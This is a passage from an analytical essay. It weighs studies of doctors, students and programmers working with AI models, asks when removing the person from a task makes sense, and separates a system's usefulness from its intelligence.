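Better models would also do little about shortages elsewhere in an organisation. He's company produced more code than people could check, and a more user-friendly editor would not have added reviewers. Managers could have hired some, relied more on automated review, or asked developers to propose fewer changes. These are design decisions in a broad sense, but they concern how work is organised, whereas Su's essay was about conversations between a machine and its users.

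### Removing the person

Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which AI alone did better than doctors, whether or not the doctors used it. In one, radiologists with AI read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it. In the other, doctors who used a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than those who didn't. These results seem to support the idea that the best design may leave the person out.

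On accuracy alone, these results favour removing the doctor from those decisions. A hospital could also let the AI handle the cases where it has proved reliable and send the others to a radiologist, so the two never have to agree on an image. The hospital would still have to decide who is responsible for mistakes and test the system on its own patients.

The same reasoning doesn't work for Bean's experiment. The models scored 94.9% because they received a complete description written by three doctors. A patient at home has no such description, and only the patient can say where it hurts. The "model alone" score therefore measures how much is possible, but a health service couldn't choose that arrangement. With an X-ray, by contrast, a model can receive the whole image without anyone describing it.

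Removing people also makes no sense when the task is meant to teach them. GPT-4 could have done the Turkish students' homework without them, but the students were there to learn mathematics. In Vaccaro's bird experiment, removing the person would have reduced accuracy from 90% to 73%. The case for removing people is strong only when the system gets all the information it needs without them and does the task better than they do, and the task isn't meant to improve their abilities.

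### Usefulness and intelligence

Bastani and Bean provide the best evidence that a system's usefulness depends on its design. In both experiments, people with a capable model did worse than people without one, and in Bastani's experiment a different design largely prevented this. No one could have predicted either result from a high benchmark score.

These experiments measured what people achieved, so they can't show that design produces intelligence. GPT Tutor got more problems right than GPT Base, but only because teachers had supplied the solutions. Its design did not teach GPT-4 any mathematics that the model could use elsewhere. The students' results are evidence about whether people benefit from a model's abilities, which matters to a tutoring company.

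These studies don't establish that design and human context matter more than compute, either. To compare the benefit of better design with that of a better model, researchers would need to give similar users an old model and a new one, each with both a basic and a careful design. METR's two experiments come closest to testing newer models on the same kind of work, but the tools had also changed, and too many programmers no longer wanted to work without them.

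It can also be hard to say whether a failure is one of design or intelligence. Doctors interview their patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and we consider this part of a doctor's skill. If developers trained a model to do the same, we would say the model had become more capable. A designer might get a similar improvement by putting a fixed questionnaire in front of GPT-4o, and we would credit the designer. The questionnaire could work very well for Bean's ten scenarios, but a model that had learned to interview might also help with an eleventh that its designers hadn't thought of.
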